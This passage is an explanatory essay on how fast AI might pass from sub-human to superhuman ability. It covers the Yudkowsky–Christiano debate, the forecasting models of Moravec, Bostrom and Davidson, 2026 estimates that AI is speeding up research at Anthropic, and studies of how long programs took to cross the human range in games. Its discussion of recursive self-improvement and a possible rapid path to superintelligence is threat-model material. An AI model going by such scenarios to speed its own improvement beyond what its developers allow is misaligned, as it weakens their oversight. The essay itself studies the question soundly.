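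Even if apes were one simple change away from culture, AI might still improve suddenly if developers overlooked something equally simple for a long time. Ngo gives the example of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the limits of early neural networks. Many AI researchers then dismissed the approach that produced today's leading systems. Ngo also suspects that a scientist who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI developers have the advantage of knowing that humans exist, but they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

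Christiano could reply that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, even in fields where people missed good ideas for years. Ngo thinks AI may be different because developers do not design most of a modern system's workings. They choose a general structure and a training method, and an automatic process adjusts an enormous number of internal settings. Developers do not understand those settings well, so they can easily miss an important idea.

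If more computing power can replace new ideas, steady growth in computing power will make progress smoother. But if new ideas help developers use computing power better, an idea that arrives late, when more computing power is available, will cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Ngo leans towards the second possibility for modern AI, though he is very uncertain.

Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. The abilities they care about would then be side effects of training, much as human technological ability was a side effect of natural selection. Christiano agrees that individual training runs can suddenly change abilities that nobody was targeting, but he denies that this happens to the AI field as a whole, where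 many developers compete to make useful products.

Ngo's 50% and 30% can't simply be multiplied to give Christiano's reply a 15% chance of being right, because that would require the two answers to be independent, and Ngo regards them as closely connected. The question about developers also sets a stricter condition than Christiano's reply needs. The reply requires developers to keep checking whether their systems are useful, which even developers with poor judgement can do, but not to find every simple improvement. Missed ideas would make progress less even, but they would have to be very large to recreate the gap between an ape and a person. Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

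### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* point by point in an online chat, and then debated it with Christiano. Alexander quotes one of Yudkowsky's main answers, that chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they're not general". Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no animal's ancestors needed, so natural selection could not have prepared an animal for each of them separately. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, but they turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering too.

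Yudkowsky takes this to show that some small changes in the design of a mind bring a huge range of new abilities at once. He thinks such changes exist regardless of what natural selection favoured, and that AI developers could come across one too. Christiano's explanation of why evolution found such a change late would not make its effect any smaller.

Yudkowsky also objects to the assumption that a slightly worse version of a technology will have a slightly smaller effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that people have, but much less than 10% of the effect on their environment. No ape can drive a car, even with ten times as many accidents as a human driver. He gives examples from business too, saying that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

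He also doubts that Christiano's explanation was very likely in advance, because he thinks theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have often deserve a low starting probability. This would make *s* small and the evidence from apes correspondingly strong. Neither of them gives a number, so the disagreement remains a matter of judgement.

The two disagree less than their tone suggests about whether general systems below human ability will exist. Yudkowsky finds it "very plausibly true" that the first broadly capable machines will be weaker than people. He also accepts that selecting for generality should make it develop at least somewhat differently than it did in evolution. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 already had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", because it could attempt many kinds of written tasks but was less intelligent than a chimpanzee in deeper respects.

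Yudkowsky asks what would stop somebody from running a promising weak system with a hundred times as much computing power. A company can buy more computers, whereas an ape cannot grow a brain a hundred times larger. If the design worked better at that scale, the weak version might be obsolete before it had much effect. Christiano disagrees because he expects competing companies to have invested heavily in every promising method by then, leaving fewer cheap improvements for one of them to find suddenly.

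Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, a program-writing model that OpenAI had recently released. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano replied that it was an impressive demonstration but still not useful, and that coding assistants would go from poor to slightly less poor as developers enlarged and improved them. He thinks the size of any jump depends on whether someone builds the first version before or after the technology is good enough to matter, and he expects people to build it somewhat before. He also predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, which the historical record can test.

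Yudkowsky's answers show that smooth progress in design need not produce smooth changes in the world. They defend the evolutionary argument less well, because examples such as Bitcoin do not address Christiano's specific reason for thinking that apes differ from AI products. Alexander was persuaded that people should not put too much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. He also notes that Yudkowsky's 2013 paper had recommended reasoning about how AI would work instead of trading analogies.

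### Larger brains that brought no such power

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a different objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom emphasises that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave people enormous power. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to be to a person what a person is to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice, but they have not built a civilisation or taken control of the lives of mice.

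The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a similar example. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent than leopards, but they do not dominate leopards and are sometimes killed by them. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls everything else there.

These examples count against reading premises 2 and 3 together as a general rule that a little more brain brings a lot more power, because most increases did not. A defender can answer that people crossed a threshold that elephants and chimpanzees did not reach. This fits the facts and is close to what Yudkowsky believes, but it weakens the conclusion. A machine at the chimpanzee's level would be close to human power only if its next improvement happened to cross the threshold. It might first go through several improvements that add very little power, as the brain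 growth from monkey to ape did.

Davis's objection doesn't affect premise 1, since people did evolve from apes in a few million years. It also doesn't change the fact that one increase in ability had enormous consequences. But it means there is no easy way to predict which increase in a machine's ability would do the same.

### A single case

Another objection in the forum post is that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees gives "a sample size of 1". Only one surviving species has developed advanced technology, so we cannot tell whether its rapid rise was typical or a coincidence. This objection mainly affects premise 4. Even if the first three premises accurately describe human history, one case is weak evidence about a different kind of mind built by a different method.

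Ngo looks for other sudden leaps in evolution and suggests the origin of multicellular organisms and the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period. He also considers invasive species, which can spread rapidly in a new habitat, and sexual selection, which can quickly produce extravagant features such as a peacock's tail. He thinks the last two are better understood as changes in what selection favours than as sudden improvements within the same environment. They therefore seem to fit Christiano's explanation of human evolution better than Yudkowsky's.

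Examples from technology do not settle the question either. Yudkowsky favours nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which went from not working to working. Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and computers, which improved over many years. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new comparison.

Our existence also cannot show that the step from ape to human was easy for evolution to find, even though it happened quickly here. As Yudkowsky himself points out, intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if it almost never evolves elsewhere.

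Natural selection took an ape's abilities to a person's in a few million years. This one case means that nobody can dismiss a rapid improvement in AI as inconceivable. To show that it is likely, supporters of the argument need an independent reason to think that AI development will follow a similar route.

### Human culture in the training data

Most of the power in premise 3 came long after the biological change. Modern humans appeared more than 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a reader in the discussion below *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, is right that cultural learning, and not a further change in the brain, produced the most powerful technologies. But he goes too far in arguing that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, since people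 with stone tools spread to far more of the world than chimpanzees ever have.

Language models do not have to repeat this process. Their developers train them on an enormous amount of writing, so they start with knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect. Another reader in the same discussion imagines somebody in 1950 with the code and computers to train a modern language model, but without the internet's text. The resulting model might not be able to do much. On this view, a large part of a language model's ability comes from human culture and not from its design.

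This creates a problem for premise 4. If apes became powerful by gaining access to accumulated knowledge, a language model already has much of that benefit and cannot make the same leap by gaining it again. Such a system may also never pass through anything like a chimpanzee's level. It can write an essay, which no chimpanzee can do, but fail at things a chimpanzee finds easy.

A broader version of the argument has the same difficulty. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes a common claim that evolution slowly created a much faster learner, the human mind, whose abilities then grew far beyond anything evolution had built in. Supporters of this claim expect AI training to create a similarly fast learner inside a machine. Pope rejects human evolution as evidence for this. The comparison is weaker for a system whose training already includes the results of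 human learning.

Yudkowsky considered a related objection in 2013, that if the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold humans crossed once, further improvements might bring much smaller gains. He answered that humans may be barely past it. People share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, and no one can copy a skill directly from an expert's brain. A group of AIs might be able to transfer complete skills and make thousands of copies of their most capable member.

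He then gives a reason to doubt his own answer. Going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. A thousand people who pass on 1% of what they learn might achieve more than a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might achieve less than a hundred million who pass on 1%. The printing press is evidence against this doubt, because it greatly improved a process that was already thousands of years old, and the industrial revolution followed.

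The objection from culture therefore leaves room for a sudden improvement, but the improvement would have to come from something language models still lack. They inherit human knowledge, but a model that cannot store new long-term memories, as GPT-5 could not in the tests described earlier, cannot by itself add to that knowledge from one task to the next. If developers gave such systems a reliable way to learn from their work and share what they learned with other copies, the systems could begin to accumulate their own culture. That would be closer to the human case than making a chimpanzee-level machine slightly more intelligent.

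## Models of how fast AI would cross the gap

Forecasters have tried to calculate a timetable for AI from the way people build it, because human evolution doesn't provide one for machines. The simplest forecasts are based only on the speed of computers. More elaborate ones add research effort, money and the help that AI gives its developers.

### Growth in hardware alone

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1999) explains in *Rise of the Robots* that the retina's circuits detect edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match the retina. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuits, so Moravec scaled up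 the retina's figure by weight and rounded the result to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

He expected robots to reach that level in four generations.

| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | Increase | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 20-fold | Learn from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million | 50-fold | Rehearse actions in a simulation and learn by imitation |
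| Human | 100 million | 20-fold | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec gives dates only for the lizard generation (2010) and the human generation (2040). Computing power increases 20,000-fold between them, or just over 14 doublings, which allows about two years per doubling. At that steady pace, the three steps would take roughly nine, twelve and nine years. When he wrote, computing power for a given price was doubling every year. At that rate, robots would take a little over four years to go from the monkey generation to the human one.

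In Moravec's forecast, the last step takes as long as the first because both need 20 times the computing power. The forecast therefore doesn't support the idea that the last step is especially short, although evolution got from apes to people much faster than from early animals to apes.

His dates were also uncertain. *Robots*, another of Moravec's timetables, puts lizard-like machines in 2020 and machines equal to larger mammals in 2030. The hardware arrived early. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress includes much more than hardware, notes in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that for a dollar an hour anyone could rent a chip that does about 100 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly the speed Moravec gave for a human brain, although his instructions and the chip's calculations are not exactly the same unit.

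Being able to rent the chip did not enable anyone to build a robot with a human mind. Moravec had written that if machines still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power, researchers would have to find out what brains had that computers did not. A less mysterious explanation is that his figure covers only the computing power needed to run a mind. Someone must first create the program, and for modern AI that requires training, which uses vastly more computing power than a single chip can supply.

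### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of progress with a general formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system by one more step. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, but if the next improvement is also twice as hard to find, the rate stays the same.

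At first, people do almost all the work of improving an AI system. As the system becomes more capable, it can do some of that work itself, such as writing code or designing experiments. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If *I* is the system's ability, *H* the outside effort, *aI* the system's own contribution and *R* the recalcitrance, then the rate of improvement is (*H* + *aI*)/*R*, and the crossover comes when *aI* = *H*.

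What happens afterwards depends on recalcitrance.

| As ability rises, recalcitrance | Progress well after the crossover |
|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before |
| Stays the same | Ability doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion | Ability grows by the same amount each year |
| Rises with the square of ability | Growth slows down |

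A system could therefore do nearly all the work of improving itself and still improve more and more slowly. Under the formula, the crossover could also come before the system reaches human level, because many weaker copies might together contribute more than the human researchers do.

Bostrom gives some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, meaning that AI would be easy to improve at that point. A new human-level system could read the internet at great speed, or its owners could buy it much more hardware. But developers already train language models on much of the internet and spend heavily on chips. Making these gains early would shorten the time AI spends below human level and leave less room for a sudden jump once it got there.

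The formula cannot produce a date by itself, because it has no unit for ability and no measurement of recalcitrance. Anyone who wants to estimate a number of years has to replace ability and recalcitrance with quantities that can be measured.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson does this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as many calculations, the effect is the same as doubling the number of chips. He divides the total into three factors:

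effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The model estimates how many years will pass between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily take over all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the number of copies needed to replace the people. Workers earn about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output, so 20% of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

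Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single product such as a self-driving car might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. A sub-human general system might well reach 20%, but a collection of narrow programs could too, so the starting point does not correspond exactly to a general system.

Davidson's best guess is that the step from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He bases this on several weak pieces of evidence. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would be a 90,000-fold increase. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller number. If a brain that is 10% larger adds about five IQ points, one ten times larger would add about 120,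 and an AI model ten times larger might take 100 times the computing power to train. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI far below people overall could automate many jobs because it is unusually good at a few things.

The gap could also be smaller if employers find it hard to split a job between a person and a machine, because they may then not use AI at all until it is nearly good enough to do the whole job. But AI might need to be trained on long projects before it can do them, which would make the gap larger than 100,000-fold.

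Davidson first assumes that AI does not help with its own development. Effective compute grows because investors spend more, engineers improve chips and researchers improve algorithms. It grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once a single training run uses a large share of the world's AI chips. At these rates, AI would cross the gap in about eight years. A more detailed simulation, still without help from AI, gives 12 years.

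He then adds three feedback loops:

- Useful AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs.
- AI does some of the research on algorithms and chips.
- AI raises the output of the whole economy, which leaves more money for chips.

Davidson uses a method from the economics of automation to estimate how much the last two loops matter. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Running more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Under his preferred estimate of that limit, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Output therefore rises twofold to eightfold if AI does half the tasks, and fourfold to 64-fold if it does three-quarters.

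With the feedback loops included, the simulated crossing takes about five years instead of 12. Davidson then ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges he thought reasonable. The median crossing was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, had almost the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years.

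The investment loop is the easiest to see in real figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

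Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. In his model, AI crosses the gap faster if it is easier to build, because the gap is smaller and companies can still devote a larger share of the world's chips to training. If AI reaches that level well before 2043, the crossing is likely to take less than three years.

The model's weakest point is its treatment of ideas. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that new ideas only reduce this amount. Yudkowsky expects some design changes to produce abilities that no realistic amount of extra computing power would have produced. If he is right, effective compute could grow steadily for years without producing human-level AI, and then somebody could find the missing idea in a month.

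### An illustration: a brain four times larger

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, connects these models to the argument from evolution. Suppose that people differ from chimpanzees only in having brains four times as large, and that AI works the same way. Developers would then need a model four times as large to go from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI.

A model four times as large needs about four times as many calculations for each piece of training data. If it also needs four times as much data, training takes 4 × 4 = 16 times the computing power. Now suppose that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The step takes

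log 16 ÷ log 12 ≈ 1.12 years, or about 13 months.

Estimates by the research institute Epoch AI make 12-fold growth a year reasonable. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the amount language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. Together these give growth of roughly 11- to 14-fold a year, which would put the step at between 12 and 14 months. More recently, the institute tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The 2024 rates may therefore understate current progress.

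The result depends much more on the assumed difference between the two brains.

| Assumed difference | Effective compute needed | Time at 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brain four times larger; training cost grows with the square of size | 16-fold | 13 months |
| Brain three times larger; training cost grows with the square of size | 9-fold | 11 months |
| Brain four times larger; training cost grows in proportion to size | 4-fold | 7 months |
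| Brain four times larger, plus a better design worth another 100-fold | 1,600-fold | 3 years |
| A design that more computing power cannot replace | No amount is enough | Until somebody finds the design |

The row with proportional cost is closer to how a child learns. A larger brain uses more energy and does more processing, but a child with a larger brain doesn't need a longer childhood. Davidson considers both versions when he uses brain size to estimate the distance in his own model.

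If the difference lies in algorithms, crossing the gap could take anywhere from no time to decades. Developers may already have the relevant idea, since they know of many methods that evolution never used. If they don't, buying chips will help only if the chips let them run the experiment that reveals it. The 13-month figure is mainly useful for showing how quickly current growth rates would cover a difference that was only a matter of size. It is not a good estimate of the real interval, because the biological evidence favours a mixture of changed learning machinery and accumulated culture over size alone.

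### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

When Davidson published his model, the research loop was mostly a prediction. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure it at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October. They studied the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

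*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The people who reached this conclusion were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

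The published measurement uses an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. It gives a speed-up of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and 1.4-fold when they include models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why including those models changes the estimate. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

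Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The finding is the best available measurement of the research loop, but it covers one company over one year.

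Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that the company had already crossed this threshold. Cotra notes that earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers a separate early warning threshold and finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it, although the reviewers agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

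Cotra explains that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, because researchers improve algorithms, while effective compute also depends on the computing power used in training. In the illustration, computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Doubling that speed would fit two years' growth into one, or 144-fold growth (12 × 12). If computing power still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year. That is more than three times the old speed, since three years at the old rate would give only a 27-fold improvement. Cotra uses a more cautious range of two to three times.

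Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or between four and nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra arrives at about ten times. She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, because a team of ten people would not get ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

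Other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4-fold at the start of the year and 1.6-fold a few months later. Anthropic then reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed. The estimates cover different dates and kinds of work, so they don't directly contradict one another, but they depend heavily on how a measurement such as lines of code is converted into a researcher's total output.

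If the doubled pace applied to the illustration, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year and the 13-month step would take less than seven months. Whether AI has reached Bostrom's crossover is harder to work out. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40%, of current progress, just short of the crossover. But if AI makes researchers ten times as productive, it supplies the equivalent of nine-tenths of their labour and the crossover has passed. The two answers differ because progress depends on more than labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more demanding milestone, AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the company says it has not reached that point.

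### What could hold the loop back

The most direct objection from critics of very fast forecasts is that experiments are a bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a large test occupies many chips for a long time, however quickly somebody wrote the code. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in algorithms as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power of 0.45. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, a company would need about 7.4 times the labour to triple its progress. If it also tripled the supply of chips, it would need only three times the labour.

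Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The speed-up is no smaller on this view, but it depends on chips, which a company cannot copy the way it copies software and which regulators could restrict.

Davidson's model includes similar limits. He makes what he calls a wild guess that an unlimited supply of human-level AI would speed up research on computer chips about 100-fold with a fixed amount of equipment. Manufacturers would still have to build and equip factories before anyone could use the better chips. He also assumes that good ideas get harder to find, which is another way of describing recalcitrance. If this difficulty rises fast enough, it can cancel the extra effort.

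So far there is little sign that these limits have stopped the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's team observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and finding no limit at twice the old speed is only weak evidence that there is none at ten times. A company with enough chips for today's experiments could run short once AI proposes ten times as many.

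Lorica points out that much of the evidence of improvement comes from tasks with clear answers. AI developers can generate such tasks in large numbers, check the results automatically and train on them. Running a business or handling a dispute provides slower and less reliable feedback, so a system might go from below to above human level in mathematics while hardly improving at either. Davidson's endpoint requires AI to do all cognitive tasks, so the time to reach it depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly. Doubling the pace of progress on well-specified tasks would not necessarily halve that time.

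## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Christiano predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Games allow a test of this, because people have been writing programs to play them since the 1950s. Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts have published case studies of the crossing time, the calendar time AI takes to get from one stated level of ability to another. Four are about games, and a fifth is about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. In the ImageNet task, a program gets five guesses at the category of each picture.

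| Task | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at a beginner's level | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956: Arthur Samuel shows his program on television | 1994: the program Chinook takes the world title | About 38 years |
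| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a leading professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012: a program beats a typical untrained person | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 years |

### Choosing the endpoints

The 1957 starting point for chess comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a program above 1000 Elo in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to 56 years. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace uses 1957, partly because she would rather make the human range look too narrow than too wide.

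Grace dates the end of the chess crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The date is approximate because the two ratings come from separate lists. Many people would choose 1997 instead, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, which would make the crossing 40 years long. Grace does not use that date because one match does not show which player is stronger overall.

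Chess programs improved at about the same speed within the human range as beyond it. Their best rating rose by roughly 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, while they were within the range, and by 47 points a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3558. They spent almost no time below the human range, because the first program that could play a complete game was already about as good as a beginner.

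Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by the editors of a Go wiki. These suggest that programs had overtaken beginners by 1987 but do not show when. Grace uses AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in May 2017 as the endpoint, so 30 years is a minimum for the crossing. As a check, Grace notes that a version from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him.

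Go programs took over thirty years to cross the human range from beginner level but only half a year from professional level, so a later starting point makes the progress look sudden. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander recalls that he once cited those six months in support of Yudkowsky's picture.

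The evidence on draughts is weaker, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns that some of it is unreliable. Nobody knows exactly how well Samuel's program played in 1956. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, who became a state champion four years later, so by then it was clearly better than a beginner. Chinook won the title in 1994 only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew after six draws. *Project Milestones*, a timeline from the University of Alberta, where Chinook was developed, attributes the win to "human frailty". The university says Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996. Depending on which dates are used for the start and end, the crossing took 32 to 40 years.

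For much of that time hardly anyone was working on draughts. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* explains that people exaggerated Samuel's 1962 win until the game seemed solved, and researchers then largely ignored it for over 25 years. Chinook's developers started in 1989 and had the title within five years. Crossing time therefore depends on how much attention a problem gets as well as how hard it is.

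The endpoint used for StarCraft is below the top of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) describes it as "high professional human level", although a table on the same page labels it "superhuman". AlphaStar's opponent in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Fortune reported in October 2019 that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of players, so a few people could still beat it. The starting point is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel.

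AlphaStar's results are also hard to interpret. Many observers complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees but finds a fair comparison harder to make than it looks. If the rules had limited the program to human speed, crossing the human range would have taken longer.

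For ImageNet, Korzekwa had to measure the human range himself. Five people from AI Impacts and its friends tried the task without training and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The crossing would have begun sometime after 2010, when the best program scored 71.8%, if the weakest of the five set the starting point, or after 2012 if the strongest did. It could therefore have taken anywhere from under three years to nearly five.

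The top of the human range for classifying ImageNet photographs is set at an error rate of 5.1%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. A program reached 4.5% in 2015. But few people classify these photographs, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) points out that nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice. If millions of people had competed to be the best at it, as they have at chess, the top of the human range would probably be higher and the crossing longer.

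Image classification also reverses the pattern in chess. Programs took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three more to pass a trained one. Of the five cases, this one looks most like Yudkowsky's drawing, with a long approach and a short human range.

The crossings that started later were shorter, but this does not necessarily mean that AI now crosses the human range faster. The studies date from 2020 and include only crossings that AI Impacts treated as finished, so one that began in 2012 could not have lasted more than eight years. The choice of tasks also matters, because a collection of famous contests will tend to miss the fastest crossings. A reader of Alexander's essay observes that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds one in adding up spreadsheets, for example, because computers surpassed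 people at arithmetic almost immediately.

### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing before he saw Grace's data. In 2017 he looked for ways to reconcile them.

One explanation, from AI Impacts, is harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so some people's brains will always work less well than the basic design allows. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts concludes that people would differ noticeably in ability however hard it was to build a better mind. If so, the similarity of their brains is poor evidence that AI will quickly go from mediocre to excellent. Alexander accepts that mutations could explain why people differ, but doubts that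 they explain why the difference is so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

Alexander also considers whether human brains are not built for tasks like chess. To catch a ball, a brain has to do something like solving complicated equations in a fraction of a second, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A poor chess player may be using a brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has learned to use more of its power directly. The worst players would then be playing almost as badly as possible, and a program could match them while being far less capable than a human brain.

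Alexander objects that driving doesn't fit this view. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, so on this view the human range should be narrow. But in 2017 his impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. Another possibility is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, but he finds it surprising that the average falls within the human range so often.

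Finally, he suggests that the human range really is enormous. He invents a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept improving at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. He offers brain volume as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brain, which is about 500 cm³. Achievement also varies widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

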